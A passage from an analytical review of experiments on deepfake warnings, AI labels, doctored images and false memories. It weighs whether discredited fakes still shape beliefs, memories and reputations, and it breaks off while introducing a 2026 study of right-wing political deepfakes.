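Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) tested a warning on far more people in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*. The two experiments each had 1,250 participants in Britain, about 250 per group. The design avoids several weaknesses of the earlier experiments, but this is not independent confirmation because Clark and Lewandowsky are among the co-authors.

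Participants first read a 400-word briefing about a hit-and-run crash that had badly injured a woman. It quoted a local politician, Christian Whittaker, who complained about the dangerous road and promised that the culprit would be caught. Most participants then watched a deepfake of a podcast interview in which a woman says she saw the driver and that it was Whittaker. The control group read the briefing but saw no video. Participants also answered five unrelated questions, such as whether the police had done a good job, to make the purpose of the experiment less obvious.

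Half of the viewers first saw a warning that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and that its content was "likely to be false". In both experiments, the warning reduced belief in Whittaker's guilt, but warned viewers still thought him guiltier than the control group did.

Spearing and colleagues also tried to make the warning work better by making the witness less credible. In the first experiment, they gave her either a British or an Indian accent, because earlier research had found that people trust foreign accents less. Viewers instead found the Indian-accented witness slightly more believable, perhaps because British listeners are better at noticing something artificial in a familiar accent.

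In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with convictions for fraud. The published test statistics imply roughly the following gaps between each group and the control group, in standard deviations:

| How the voiceover described the witness | No warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|
| Respected doctor | 2.3 | 1.5 |
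| Socialite with fraud convictions | 1.3 | 1.0 |

The warning alone removed about a third of the effect, and discrediting the witness alone removed about 40 per cent. Together they removed about half, which matches the researchers' estimate. The warning made less difference when viewers already distrusted the witness. By the same calculation, the warning in the first experiment removed about 40 per cent of the effect.

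These shares are lower than the 63 per cent in the bribe experiment, though within its wide margin of error. The wording may explain some of the difference, because a viewer who reads that an accusation is "likely to be false" can still think it might be true. The witness's fraud convictions shouldn't have mattered to viewers who fully accepted that the interview was fabricated, since she never gave the testimony. But they did matter to warned viewers, which suggests that many were still treating her words as testimony.

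Spearing and colleagues were somewhat surprised that the video still had so much influence, because corrections often eliminate the effect of false accusations on people's impressions of someone. *Did he or didn’t he* describes the evidence on this as mixed, however. The researchers suggest that the video remained influential because the briefing offered no other suspect, so rejecting the video meant not knowing who drove the car in the crash.

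That explanation fits the crash better than it fits the confessions. Nobody had reported missing money before Carter appeared in the bar, and nothing about Amelia Palmer needed explaining. If a labelled video has a similar influence whether or not there is a gap to fill, there must be another cause.

### Labels that say "AI" without saying "false"

Many labels tell viewers only that AI made something. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) tested such a label on text. In 2024, 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model wrote the argument, told others that a human policy expert did, and gave the rest no author.

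The arguments raised support for the policies by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Of the people who got a label, 92 per cent believed it, but the AI label did not make the argument less persuasive. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96, so any reduction was probably no more than about 18 per cent of the arguments' effect. Results were similar when the researchers left out people who hadn't believed the label.

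This result concerns a different kind of label from those on fakes, though people sometimes cite it as evidence that labels on fakes don't work. The researchers had corrected the factual errors in the arguments, and the quality of an argument for paying athletes doesn't depend on who wrote it, so it was reasonable to ignore the label. A video of a bribe is different because its value as evidence depends entirely on how it was made. Calling the model an "expert" may also have cancelled out any distrust of AI, as Gallegos and colleagues acknowledge.

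*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) tested labels on social media posts with AI images that fact-checkers or journalists had identified as misleading. Across two experiments with 7,579 Americans, labels reduced belief in the posts' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. The effect varied with the label's wording. In the first experiment, "AI-generated" reduced belief by 0.14 and "manipulated" by 0.27. In the second, a label that mentioned AI and also said the image could mislead people reduced it by 0.34.

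Labelling a picture as fake helps, and it seems to help more when the label describes what is wrong with the picture. These reductions are much smaller than those for the deepfake confessions. One likely reason is that the labels were part of a post, and participants did another task before they rated their belief. Spearing and colleagues point out that their warning stayed on the screen by itself for at least five seconds, and that people may not notice subtler labels online. Wittenberg and colleagues compared labelled posts with unlabelled ones and had no group that never saw the images, so their results don't show how much influence the labelled images still had.

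### Whether people were judging a story

The most serious objection to the confession experiments is that John Carter doesn't exist. The deepfake and the scenario were fictional too, so there was no fact about whether he was guilty. Participants might have treated the clip as they would a film and answered that, in the story, he took the money. They would then have been answering a different question from the one the researchers had in mind, and their answers wouldn't show that they had failed to discount a fake.

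Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that this "nested fiction" could explain part of the influence. They reply that people readily make moral judgements about fictional characters, and that few viewers would call a film villain innocent because the film is made up. They also note that participants explained their answers in their own words, and none seemed confused about what was fictional.

The first reply doesn't help much. Film viewers are right to call the villain guilty because the film determines what happened in its story, but a deepfake is supposed to be worthless as evidence of what its subject did. If participants treated the clip like a film, their answers show that they understood the plot, but are little evidence of what they would believe about a real official.

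The second reply is better, though someone who takes the clip as a story would have no confusion to report. An answer such as "he admitted that he took the money" fits either interpretation.

The effect of the warnings is stronger evidence that not everyone was judging the story in the clip. The specific warning reduced the average guilt rating from 2.14 to 0.62. If everyone had been judging the story, a warning that the clip was fake should have made no difference, just as a reminder that a film is fictional doesn't make its villain innocent. At least some participants must have understood that, within the scenario, the real Carter might never have said those words. Others may still have answered about the story, in which case the average would exaggerate how much a labelled deepfake influences beliefs about a real person.

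The hit-and-run experiments are less open to this objection. In the video, a witness accuses someone else, so viewers have to decide whether her claim is true of a crash they have read about separately. They are less likely to mistake that for a question about the plot of the video. But Whittaker is fictional too, and the accusation was the only information about the driver's identity. Participants may have assumed that the researchers would only include a video if it was relevant. That assumption is sensible in ordinary conversation, and it could make people use evidence that they would ignore elsewhere.

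Clark and Lewandowsky also considered whether participants were guessing what the researchers wanted, for example by suspecting that the warning was a trick and the video was real. They reply that the written explanations contained no sign of this, and that the video also influenced people who said they thought it was fake. This makes deliberate guessing unlikely, but it doesn't rule out an unspoken assumption that a video in an experiment must be there for a reason.

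An experiment with a real event would deal with most of these problems. Participants could watch a labelled deepfake that accuses a real but little-known official of something, then bet money on whether the accusation is true, which the researchers could check against the official's record. A person who treated the video as a story would have no reason to bet that the accusation was true. The experiment would need careful safeguards because it could harm the official even if the researchers explained the deception thoroughly to participants afterwards.

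### Plausible videos of strangers

All of these deepfakes showed things that happen in real life, such as officials taking bribes, vegans lapsing and drivers fleeing accidents. Viewers also didn't know the people shown, so they had almost no basis for judging whether the videos were plausible.

Most of the people who thought the confessions were fake said they could tell from something in the video, including 24 of the 30 in the vegan experiment. About half of them used the content anyway. The results therefore offer some evidence about crude fakes as well as labelled ones, as long as the content is believable.

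Absurd content could greatly reduce the influence of a labelled fake. Spearing and colleagues suggest that warnings may work better when a deepfake clearly contradicts what a well-known person has said or done. An implausible fake gives viewers even more reason for disbelief, because they can reject the event as well as the recording. The 37 per cent of the effect that remained after the warning about John Carter therefore can't be used to estimate how much the whale video would influence viewers.

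## Whether crude or absurd images change what people remember

The people accused in the labelled deepfakes were invented, and so were their offences. People can compare a fake of a real event with what they remember, which ought to make the fake easier to reject, but it might also change their memory of the event.

Psychologists distinguish between believing that an event happened and remembering it. For example, most people believe they were born in a particular town, though nobody remembers it. A doctored picture could affect the belief, the memory or both.

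Before AI image generators existed, researchers studied this question with edited photographs. Sacchi, Agnoli and Loftus (2007), in *Changing History*, used pictures of the 1989 protest in Beijing's Tiananmen Square and a 2003 anti-war march in Rome. The study had 299 participants, according to UC Irvine's *Researchers find memory can be manipulated by photos* (2007). People who saw the doctored Beijing picture estimated that more people had taken part. The doctored Rome picture added signs of unrest to a peaceful march. People who saw it recalled more fighting, damage and injuries, and were less inclined to join future protests.

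Nash describes a later study in which Frenda and colleagues showed participants doctored photos of wholly invented events, such as Barack Obama shaking hands with an Iranian president. Nearly half of the participants said they remembered the events happening.

Sacchi and colleagues meant these pictures to be convincing. They thought this was crucial because people would immediately reject an obvious forgery instead of thinking about what it showed.

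### Botched photographs of a royal wedding

Nash tested that idea with three experiments on British adults. In the first, 203 people answered questions about the torch relay before the 2012 London Olympics. One group saw a genuine photo of a runner passing cheering crowds. Another saw the photo after a graphic artist had added riot police and anti-Olympic placards, and a third saw the same fake with a note that it had been "Photoshopped".

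The other two experiments, with 174 and 217 people, used a photo of Prince William and Kate Middleton driving past crowds on their wedding day in 2011. The artist made two versions with protesters and police added, one edited carefully and one edited badly. In the badly edited version, some of the additions were the wrong size or colour, and a police motorcycle had no front wheel.

Nash then removed the photo and asked people to answer from memory. His main question, which he had chosen in advance, was how many of every thousand spectators had come to protest. The table shows the median answers.

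| Experiment | Genuine photo | Convincing fake | Labelled or botched fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torch relay (labelled fake) | 5 | 35 | 10 |
| Royal wedding, first (botched fake) | 3 | 11 | 10 |
| Royal wedding, second (botched fake) | 10 | 20 | 10 |

In the last experiment, the botched photo produced the same median as the genuine one. Nash still found a statistically significant difference between the two groups, because his test compared all the answers and more of the people who had seen the botched photo gave high estimates. (One sentence in his paper gives the direction of this result the wrong way round, but his table and effect sizes are clear.)

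A few people gave enormous estimates, so Nash based his effect sizes on ranks. He calculated how often a random viewer of the fake would give a higher estimate than a random viewer of the genuine photo, then converted this into an equivalent of d. Across the three experiments, d was 0.70 for the convincing fakes and 0.50 for the labelled and botched ones. A d of 0.50 means that someone who had seen a labelled or botched fake would give a higher estimate than someone who had seen the genuine photo about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the fake had no effect.

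Nash correctly concludes that making the fakes unconvincing did not reliably reduce their influence, but the unconvincing fakes may still have been less influential than the convincing ones. The difference between them was −0.20 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.40 to 0.00), so the flaws and the label might have made no difference, or they might have removed more than half of the effect.

The effect was also narrow. Only eight of Nash's 28 comparisons between groups across the three experiments showed a significant difference. When he combined the experiments, the unconvincing fakes had raised estimates of protesters and arrests, but they had no clear effect on how violent people thought the protesters were, how well they thought the police had kept control, or whether they would attend a similar event. The estimates of protesters were still low, with people who saw an unconvincing fake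 typically answering that 1 per cent of the crowd had come to protest.

It is less clear how many of them knew that the picture was fake. The volunteers who rated the botched photo as unconvincing already knew that every picture was doctored. Nobody told the participants in the wedding experiments this, and they may have been less observant. Even someone who noticed the motorcycle might have assumed that the placards were real. The label on the torch relay photo meant that people didn't have to spot the editing themselves, but they might still have assumed that parts of the photo were real.

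Participants probably weren't just giving Nash the answers they thought he wanted. In the last experiment, he told them the study was about patriotism and added questions about policing to mislead anyone who was suspicious. Only five came close to guessing the real purpose, and he excluded them.

He suggests two other explanations. Seeing protesters and police may make the idea of unrest come to mind more easily, and people may mistake this ease for a memory of the event. Or the picture may remind them of protests they have seen elsewhere, and they may attach those images to the wedding. Genuine photos can have a similar effect even when they aren't evidence that an event happened. Strange, Garry and colleagues found that photos led people to "immediately and confidently remember" news events that had never happened.

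The media had speculated about protests before both events, although there was little disruption. A viewer who vaguely remembered that coverage might reasonably guess higher after seeing a placard, even a badly pasted one. The experiments therefore give good evidence that a crude fake can affect answers about a real event when its content is believable, but they didn't test absurd content, such as a dragon above the royal carriage.

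### A video that few viewers found credible

Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler's *Beyond Credibility* provides similar evidence from video. In spring 2023, they showed each of 802 Austrians one of four versions of a Facebook post about Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. The genuine clip came from an interview about Christianity in Europe. The other three posts had a caption claiming that she "openly admits" that only Christian refugees from Ukraine are welcome.

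One of those three used the genuine clip. Another used a cruder edit that combined the clip with sound from other interviews. For the third, a deepfake, a voice imitator recorded the false message and the researchers used a phone app to match von der Leyen's lips to it. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how credible the post was and how far they agreed that she supported giving preference to Christian refugees.

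| Version | Credibility of the post | Agreement with the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine clip, accurate caption | 3.78 | 3.47 |
| Genuine clip, false caption | 3.36 | 3.87 |
| Cruder edit, false caption | 3.28 | 4.25 |
| Deepfake, false caption | 2.73 | 4.01 |

(The paper gives the deepfake's credibility as 2.37, but its confidence intervals imply 2.73.)

The deepfake was the least credible version, yet people who saw it agreed with the claim more than those who saw the genuine post (d = 0.30). The cruder edit had a somewhat larger effect (d = 0.44), but the difference between the two fakes could easily be due to chance. The deepfake also lowered ratings of von der Leyen's integrity from 4.06 to 3.54. In a further analysis, credibility did not explain the effect on belief. Weikmann and colleagues take this as tentative evidence that credibility and effects on belief can arise independently.

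This may fall short of a false belief, however. Four is the midpoint of the scale, so the average viewer of either fake was close to undecided. The genuine post also scored below the midpoint for credibility, which suggests that these viewers distrusted the whole format.

The false caption may also explain much of the effect. With the genuine clip, it raised agreement by 0.40 points, compared with 0.54 for the deepfake. The smaller increase wasn't statistically significant, but neither was the difference between the two increases. Weikmann and colleagues found no effect on agreement with three other false claims about the EU and its politicians in general.

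As with the wedding photo, the claim was believable even though the video looked fake. Von der Leyen is a Christian Democrat, and there had been real reports of discrimination against refugees at the EU's borders. Someone could distrust the video and still think it reflected her views.

### False memories from synthetic video

Nash and Weikmann's group mostly measured beliefs, but other researchers have asked people whether they remember events they saw only in synthetic media. Murphy and Flynn's *Deepfake false memories* (2022) reports two experiments in which 682 people saw invented news stories as text alone, with a photo, or with a deepfake. Some participants reported false memories after seeing the deepfakes, but the deepfakes did not consistently produce more false memories than the other formats.

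Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2023), in *Face/Off*, used film remakes that don't exist, such as a version of *The Matrix* starring Will Smith. Each of the 436 participants saw two invented remakes among four real ones, some with a clip and some as a short description. On average, 49 per cent "remembered" an invented remake. The rate for each film was about the same with a deepfake as with text:

| Invented remake | Deepfake | Text |
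|---|---|---|
| *Captain Marvel* | 75% | 70% |
| *Indiana Jones* | 42% | 44% |
| *The Matrix* | 39% | 45% |
| *The Shining* | 40% | 39% |

The 49 per cent is less alarming than it sounds, because it includes anyone who said they had heard of the remake, even if they had never seen any of it. A real *Captain Marvel* film had come out a year before the supposed remake, so some people may just have recognised the title.

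Participants also didn't know at that point that any of the films were invented. When told that some might be, they rated the fakes at 30 on a scale from 0 (definitely not real) to 100 (definitely real), compared with 66 for the real remakes. The researchers didn't ask the memory question again, so the experiment can't show whether the false memories persisted once people doubted the fakes.

A video can be no better than a sentence at creating a false memory. Murphy and colleagues point to an earlier study about a childhood balloon ride that never happened, in which misleading text produced false memories in 80 per cent of people and a doctored photo in only 50 per cent. One possible reason is that readers have to imagine the scene, and can later mistake what they imagined for something they experienced.

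AI edits can also distort memories of things people have seen. In *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024), 200 Americans looked at 24 photos and then played Pac-Man for two minutes. They then saw the photos again, either unchanged or altered, and answered questions about the originals. The edits included adding a military vehicle and changing a woman's expression.

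People who saw the unchanged photos twice gave wrong answers to 18.9 per cent of the questions about the 12 pictures that the researchers had chosen to edit. The figure was 31.4 per cent for people who saw AI-edited versions and 38.7 per cent for those who saw AI videos made from the edited versions. The difference between the edited photos and the videos was not statistically significant, so the study gives only weak evidence that movement increased the errors.

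Every group saw the label "AI-enhanced image", including the group whose pictures hadn't changed, so the study can't show whether the label helped. The label would be a poor warning anyway, because "enhanced" suggests brighter colours rather than an added army vehicle, and the researchers had told participants they were judging a filter.

This is an example of the misinformation effect, in which misleading information changes what people report about something they witnessed earlier. Loftus, Sutton and colleagues (2025) review fifty years of research on the effect in *The history of an idea*. They explain that people may accept misinformation more readily after a delay because they are less able to notice that it conflicts with the original event. Subtle edits are hard to notice even after a few minutes. Most people should notice an absurd edit, such as a whale at the wedding, at once because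 it would plainly conflict with the original.

### How far implausibility protects memory

Experiments on childhood memories support this expectation. Hart and colleagues (2006) describe a study by Pezdek and colleagues, who convinced 15 per cent of participants that they had once been lost in a shopping mall, but couldn't convince anyone that they had received an enema. Pezdek's group suggested that the enema might have seemed inconsistent with what people believed about their childhood, or that people might have known too little about enemas to imagine one.

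A synthetic video can show viewers exactly what an unfamiliar event would look like, so unfamiliarity is no longer an obstacle. It does much less to make an implausible event seem plausible, because a detailed picture of a president riding a whale gives nobody a reason to think that presidents ride whales.

People also seem to reject implausible events very quickly. Mazzoni (2007), in *Did you witness demonic possession*, secretly timed students as they judged whether various events had happened to them before age six. They answered much faster when an event seemed highly implausible than when it seemed even somewhat plausible. They may not have searched their memories for the highly implausible events at all, which would leave little chance of mistaking an imagined scene for a real one.

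This protection lasts only while the event remains implausible. Mazzoni, Loftus and Kirsch (2001), in *Changing beliefs about implausible autobiographical events*, tested this using demonic possession. According to the University of Washington's *New wave of exorcisms seen* (2000), they recruited nearly 200 Italian students who considered possession highly implausible and were confident they had never witnessed it as children. Some later read accounts that made it seem more plausible. The researchers also asked these students about their fears and told them that witnessing a possession had probably caused those fears.

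About 18 per cent of these students came to think that they had witnessed one, according to *Beware a rash of exorcisms*, a news story republished by the Cult Education Institute. The American Scholar's *Demons Where Once There Were None* puts the number at only four, which would mean a group of about 22. The four had changed their beliefs, which isn't the same as acquiring a vivid memory.

In the follow-up experiments, reading the accounts made students think it more likely that they had witnessed a possession, even without the false explanation of their fears, but only if the accounts were set in the present day. Context could also make a fake seem more plausible. A video of two senators brawling in the chamber may seem absurd until the viewer reads that something similar happened last year.

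In the best-known study of an impossible memory, researchers showed people a fake advertisement in which visitors to Disneyland could meet Bugs Bunny. No one could have met him there, because he belongs to Warner Brothers, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Grand Illusions Of Memory* explains. Yet 16 per cent of the people who saw the advertisement later thought they had, according to University of Washington's *I tawt I taw a bunny wabbit at Disneyland* (2001).

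An impossible event can still seem plausible, so this study doesn't prove that absurdity offers no protection, although people sometimes treat it as proof. Children do meet people in cartoon costumes at Disneyland, and a viewer would have to think about who owns the character to spot the problem. Nothing suggests that the participants recognised the advertisement as fake. The study is a reason to worry about fakes that only an expert would find absurd, such as a video of an impossible operation that a doctor might laugh at but other viewers might accept.

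### Remembering without believing

The psychologist Jean Piaget vividly remembered someone trying to kidnap him when he was a small child. Years later he learned that his nanny had made the story up, but he still had the memory. In *Nonbelieved Memories* (Mazzoni, Scoboria and Harvey, 2010), about 20 per cent of the people surveyed reported at least one vivid memory of an event that they no longer believed had happened.

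In *On the persuadability of memory*, Nash, Wheeler and Hope (2015) explain how this is possible. People can use all sorts of evidence to decide whether an event happened, including what others tell them, but to decide whether they remember it, they rely more on qualities of the mental image, such as how detailed it is and how easily it comes to mind. A nanny's confession is excellent evidence that there was no kidnapping, but it doesn't make the image any less vivid. Persuasion should therefore change beliefs more easily than memories.

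Andrew Clark (not the deepfake researcher), Nash and colleagues used doctored video to produce this separation between belief and memory in the laboratory in *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events* (2012). Twenty people copied a researcher's simple actions, such as clapping or saluting, on camera. Two days later they watched a recording that falsely suggested they had performed two other actions. About four hours later, the researchers told them which clips were fake. Participants rated their belief in and memory of the actions from 1 to 8, both before and after learning this.

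| Action | Belief before | Belief after | Memory before | Memory after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Really performed | 7.15 | 6.48 | 7.30 | 6.48 |
| Faked in the video | 5.93 | 2.63 | 5.78 | 3.73 |
| Neither performed nor faked | 2.20 | 2.83 | 2.33 | 2.55 |

The last row is a no-exposure baseline. Once people knew which clips were fake, their belief in the faked actions was no higher than the baseline. But their memory ratings were still 1.18 points above it, about a third of the original gap.

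Twenty people is a very small sample, and the remaining memories were mostly weak, with an average rating below the scale's midpoint. Participants had also just watched videos that appeared to show them doing these things, so some may have been reporting a memory of the video. Such a report would be accurate, but the memory could still become a problem if they later forgot where the image came from.

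A thorough explanation can remove most false memories as well as false beliefs. In *Unringing the bell*, researchers persuaded people that an invented childhood event had happened to them, until 68 per cent reported remembering or believing it. This fell to 14 per cent after a full explanation, and to 12 per cent three days later. By then, people still believed only two of the remaining memories.

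A label that comes before the video might help prevent such memories from forming. Nash, Wheeler and Hope describe a theory in which people who firmly believe an event happened become less strict about what they accept as a memory of it. If the theory is right, someone who knows from the start that the mayor's bribe is fake should be stricter, and so less likely to mistake the image of the envelope for a memory of a real event. They should be even less likely to make that mistake with the president on the whale.

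It is uncertain whether people can form a false memory of an event they never believed happened. Before Clark, Nash and colleagues revealed the fakes, participants rated memory above belief for 15 per cent of the faked actions. But they did the same for 17.5 per cent of the actions that had never come up, so those cases may be little more than noise in the ratings.

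## Whether damage to a person's reputation outlasts disbelief

A feeling, like a memory, may outlast the belief that produced it. Suppose someone watches the video of the mayor and the envelope, feels disgusted, and then learns that the video is fake. They may stop believing in the bribe at once but still like the mayor a little less. That would harm the mayor even if every viewer, if asked, correctly said that no bribe had taken place.

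### Belief echoes

These leftover effects take their name from *Belief Echoes*, by the political scientist Emily Thorson (2016). She reports three experiments in which negative political information kept shaping people's attitudes after it was discredited, even when the correction came immediately. As *Did he or didn't he* describes her design, participants read that a fictional candidate had accepted donations from a convicted felon, then read that this was false. They rated the candidate more negatively than people who had never read the allegation, but only if the candidate belonged to the party they opposed.

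In her dissertation, also called *Belief Echoes* (2013), Thorson distinguishes two ways this can happen. In an affective echo, the accusation moves people's feelings more than the correction does, and they are largely unaware of it. For example, a bribery story might lower a mayor's rating from 60 to 40 on a 100-point scale, and the correction might bring it back only to 55. In a cognitive echo, people accept that the claim is false but reason that its existence makes other bad claims about the person more likely to be true. They might think nobody would bother to invent a bribery story about an honest mayor.

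An affective echo is a feeling without a belief, whereas someone with a cognitive echo has come to believe something new about the mayor, though not that this bribe took place. That person's reasoning may have some merit when an accusation takes effort to invent, but it is weak for AI video, because anyone can make a clip of any mayor in minutes. Thorson found affective echoes among supporters of both parties, and cognitive echoes mainly when the false claim fitted what people already thought. The result for the felon's donations therefore looks more like a cognitive echo.

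Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test in *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates*. They invented 27 candidates and wrote social media posts accusing them of misconduct, such as bribery, racism or sexual harassment, based on real accusations that journalists had debunked. Each participant saw a third of the candidates accused and then cleared, a third accused and never cleared, and a third in neutral posts only. The refutations came from what looked like a verified news account and explained how the false story had arisen, so they were more thorough than most labels on videos.

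Participants rated the cleared candidates lower than candidates nobody had accused, in both the first experiment (437 people, d = 0.56) and the second (517 people, d = 0.50). The gap was smaller after about half an hour (d = 0.27 in both experiments), but in the second experiment it was still there two days later (d = 0.27). Each d is the average gap divided by how much the gap varied from person to person, so it isn't directly comparable with a d between separate groups.

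The refutations repaired most of the damage. When participants rated the candidates immediately after reading, refuted accusations lowered the ratings about a quarter as much as unrefuted ones did. Two days later, they lowered the ratings about two fifths as much, but by then the unrefuted accusations had also lost most of their effect.

Forgetting doesn't seem to explain the remaining damage. When Cohen and colleagues looked only at candidates whose posts participants later recognised correctly, the gap was still there, including after two days. However, some participants may have recognised the refutation without believing it, and still suspected that the candidate was guilty.

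### Accusations that people can put aside

Other researchers have found that people discount a false accusation completely. Ecker and Rodricks (2020), in *Do False Allegations Persist?*, gave participants a list of things a fictitious person had supposedly done. For some participants, the list included domestic violence, an accusation the researchers later retracted. After the retraction, the accusation had no effect on how participants rated his character or what they expected him to do, even when his name suggested a background that people stereotypically associate with domestic violence.

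*Did he or didn't he* reports three similar experiments, each with about 300 Americans. Participants read 27 statements about a man called John, most of them mundane, such as that he likes to sing in the car. For some participants, one statement accused him of something nasty, and for some of those, a later statement retracted it. The table shows how much lower or higher the participants who read the accusation rated John's likeability, on a scale from 1 to 7, than those who didn't.

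| Accusation | Not retracted | Retracted |
|---|---|---|
| Had an affair with his best friend's wife | −0.74 | −0.15 |
| Kicked his dog hard in the head | −1.51 | −0.31 |
| Cut down his neighbours' beloved tree | −0.69 | +0.08 |

Only the story about the dog had a statistically significant effect after the retraction. The combined estimate for the three experiments was −0.13 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.35 to 0.09. This interval is compatible with either no remaining damage or a modest amount.

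These results are closer to those of Cohen and colleagues than they first appear. About a fifth of the damage remained after two of the retractions and none after the third. In Cohen and colleagues' study, about a quarter remained in the immediate ratings of the candidates. Each person in that study rated candidates of every kind, which makes a small difference easier to detect. If the true effect is small, experiments with 100 people per group will detect it only some of the time.

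The type of person accused may matter too. Readers have no reason to expect that John kicks dogs, but many people expect politicians to be corrupt, so a bribery story fits what they already believe even after it is refuted. Cohen and colleagues also suggest that people who judge many candidates from two posts each may have less attention to spare for updating their impressions than people who learn about a single man. Scrolling through social media is more like judging many candidates.

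Ecker and Rodricks did find tentative evidence that the retracted accusation had one effect, on how participants rated a picture of the person's face. We would expect this from an affective echo, since someone can decide that an accusation is irrelevant to a man's character and still find his face a little less pleasant. But the evidence was too weak to support much of a conclusion by itself.

Ecker, Lewandowsky and Apai found in 2011 that emotional falsehoods were no harder to correct than unemotional ones. This is good evidence against the idea that emotion protects a false belief. It is weaker evidence on whether feelings survive a correction, because experiments of this type test people's memory of an event and the inferences they draw about it, as *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* explains. A participant could stop blaming someone for an accident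 and still feel uneasy about them.

Cohen and colleagues suspect that emotion contributes to the leftover damage. The damage was greater among people who said they relied on intuition when deciding what to believe, although the correlations were weak (0.28 in the first experiment and 0.14 in the second). *Effects of inoculation interventions on impressions of mock political candidates* offers some further support. Across 11 studies, videos and games that taught people to notice manipulative techniques, such as emotionally charged language, reduced the effect of accusations on ratings of invented candidates. The training helped most when it was unclear whether an accusation was true, but it also helped somewhat when a refutation had clearly shown the accusation to be false.

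All these experiments used written accusations. A video might leave a stronger feeling because the viewer sees the politician's face and hears the offending words. Clark and Lewandowsky found that labelled confessions raised ratings of guilt, but guilt is a question of fact, so those ratings can't show whether dislike outlasts disbelief.

### Less credible but more damaging

The clearest sign that damage to a person's reputation might outlast disbelief comes from *Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* (2024). Michael Hameleers, Toni van der Meer and Tom Dobber of the University of Amsterdam showed 1,187 people in the United States and the Netherlands deepfakes of a prominent Democratic politician saying either something plausible or something implausible. Participants found the plausible deepfake much more credible, but the implausible ones damaged their opinion of the politician more.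 The researchers conclude that a deepfake doesn't have to be credible to damage a politician's standing. The deepfake of Ursula von der Leyen in *Beyond Credibility* also fits this conclusion. It lowered ratings of her integrity, although viewers found it the least credible version.

The implausible deepfakes contained different messages, and some messages would be more damaging than others if genuine. This makes it hard to conclude that people recognised the implausible deepfakes as fake and thought worse of the politician anyway.

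*How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate from Reality?* (Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber, 2025) shows how large this difference can be. It reports how 601 Americans reacted in July 2022 to a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives. One group saw a genuine video, and others saw deepfakes. In the plausible deepfake, she said that Republicans and Democrats should come closer together, as she had often said in reality. In the implausible ones, she attacked her own party or praised her opponents.

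A viewer who fully believed the plausible clip would have learned almost nothing new about Pelosi, while one who believed that she had turned on her own party might change their opinion of her considerably. The researchers report that participants found the videos about equally negative and emotional, so the implausible clips weren't just nastier in tone. But equally harsh speeches can still differ in what a viewer would learn about the speaker's loyalty.

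The 2025 study also helps show how many people recognise such fakes. After the video, the researchers asked participants only for their general thoughts, without mentioning authenticity, and then sorted the answers. The last row of the table is the percentage left after subtracting the published percentages from 100%.

| Reaction | Plausible deepfake | Implausible deepfakes |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted it as authentic | 69.6% | 38.5% |
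| Doubted it | 7.4% | 18.7% |
| Were sure it was fake | 3.7% | 20.5% |
| Said something else | 19.3% | 22.3% |

Only about a fifth of the people who saw an implausible deepfake said they were sure it was fake, and nearly twice as many accepted it. These figures probably understate how many people recognized the fake, because some may have noticed it without mentioning it. The researchers also counted people as accepting the video if they responded to the speech as though Pelosi had given it. Still, most of these viewers clearly didn't find an implausible video obviously fake.

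With such a mixture of viewers, an implausible deepfake can do more damage than a plausible one without affecting anybody who recognises it. Suppose that only those who accept a video change their opinion of Pelosi. Those who accept the implausible one lower their rating by 1.3 points on a seven-point scale, and those who accept the plausible one lower it by 0.3 points:

implausible: 0.385 × 1.3 = 0.50 points

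plausible: 0.696 × 0.3 = 0.21 points

The implausible video would then be less credible on average but more than twice as damaging, the same pattern as in the 2024 experiment. People who merely doubted the video could add to the difference, since it is reasonable to think a little less of the speaker when a shocking speech has a fair chance of being real.

The reasons people gave for their doubts suggest another explanation. For the implausible clips, the most common reason was that they didn't match Pelosi's known views (47.1 per cent), followed by signs of manipulation (41.8 per cent). But 29.6 per cent mentioned her lack of sincerity, as did 40.0 per cent for the plausible clip. Many of these viewers thought Pelosi had really given the speech but didn't mean it. Some said she seemed to be reading from a script or speaking under duress.

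A viewer who does not suspect that a speech is fake may well call it "not credible" because the politician seems hypocritical, and think less of the politician as a result. Researchers who look only at average credibility and average ratings of the politician could mistake this for evidence that a fake does damage even when viewers recognise it.

Someone can also recognise a fake because they already dislike its target. One participant refused to believe that Pelosi would say such a thing because "she has no respect for Donald Trump or our country". This person thought the words in the video were better than what Pelosi would really say, and a fake could hardly have made their opinion of her much worse. Still, Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to call the deepfakes inauthentic.

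The 2024 experiment also appears not to have compared the deepfake with other media. In *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, Ching, Twomey and colleagues (2025) reviewed 22 studies of how deepfakes affect beliefs, memories and behaviour, and judged the early evidence inconclusive. They criticise many of the experiments for lacking such a comparison, and list none for this one. Without a text version of the same speech, we can't tell how much of the damage came from the video and how much from the words.

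A better experiment would use fake videos of two politicians, one who might well say something offensive and one who never would, giving the same speech so that both videos are equally offensive. Researchers would also ask viewers how sure they were that the video was fake, then compare the ratings from those who were certain with ratings from people who saw neither video. Viewers who are certain may differ from the others to begin with, so it would help to ask everyone for their opinion of the politicians a few days earlier.

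### Two forged speeches over a week

Hameleers, Marina Tulin and their colleagues followed viewers for longer in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026). Petrova (2026) reports in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* that the experiment took place in 2021 and included more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants answered questions at the start, two days later, and three days after that.

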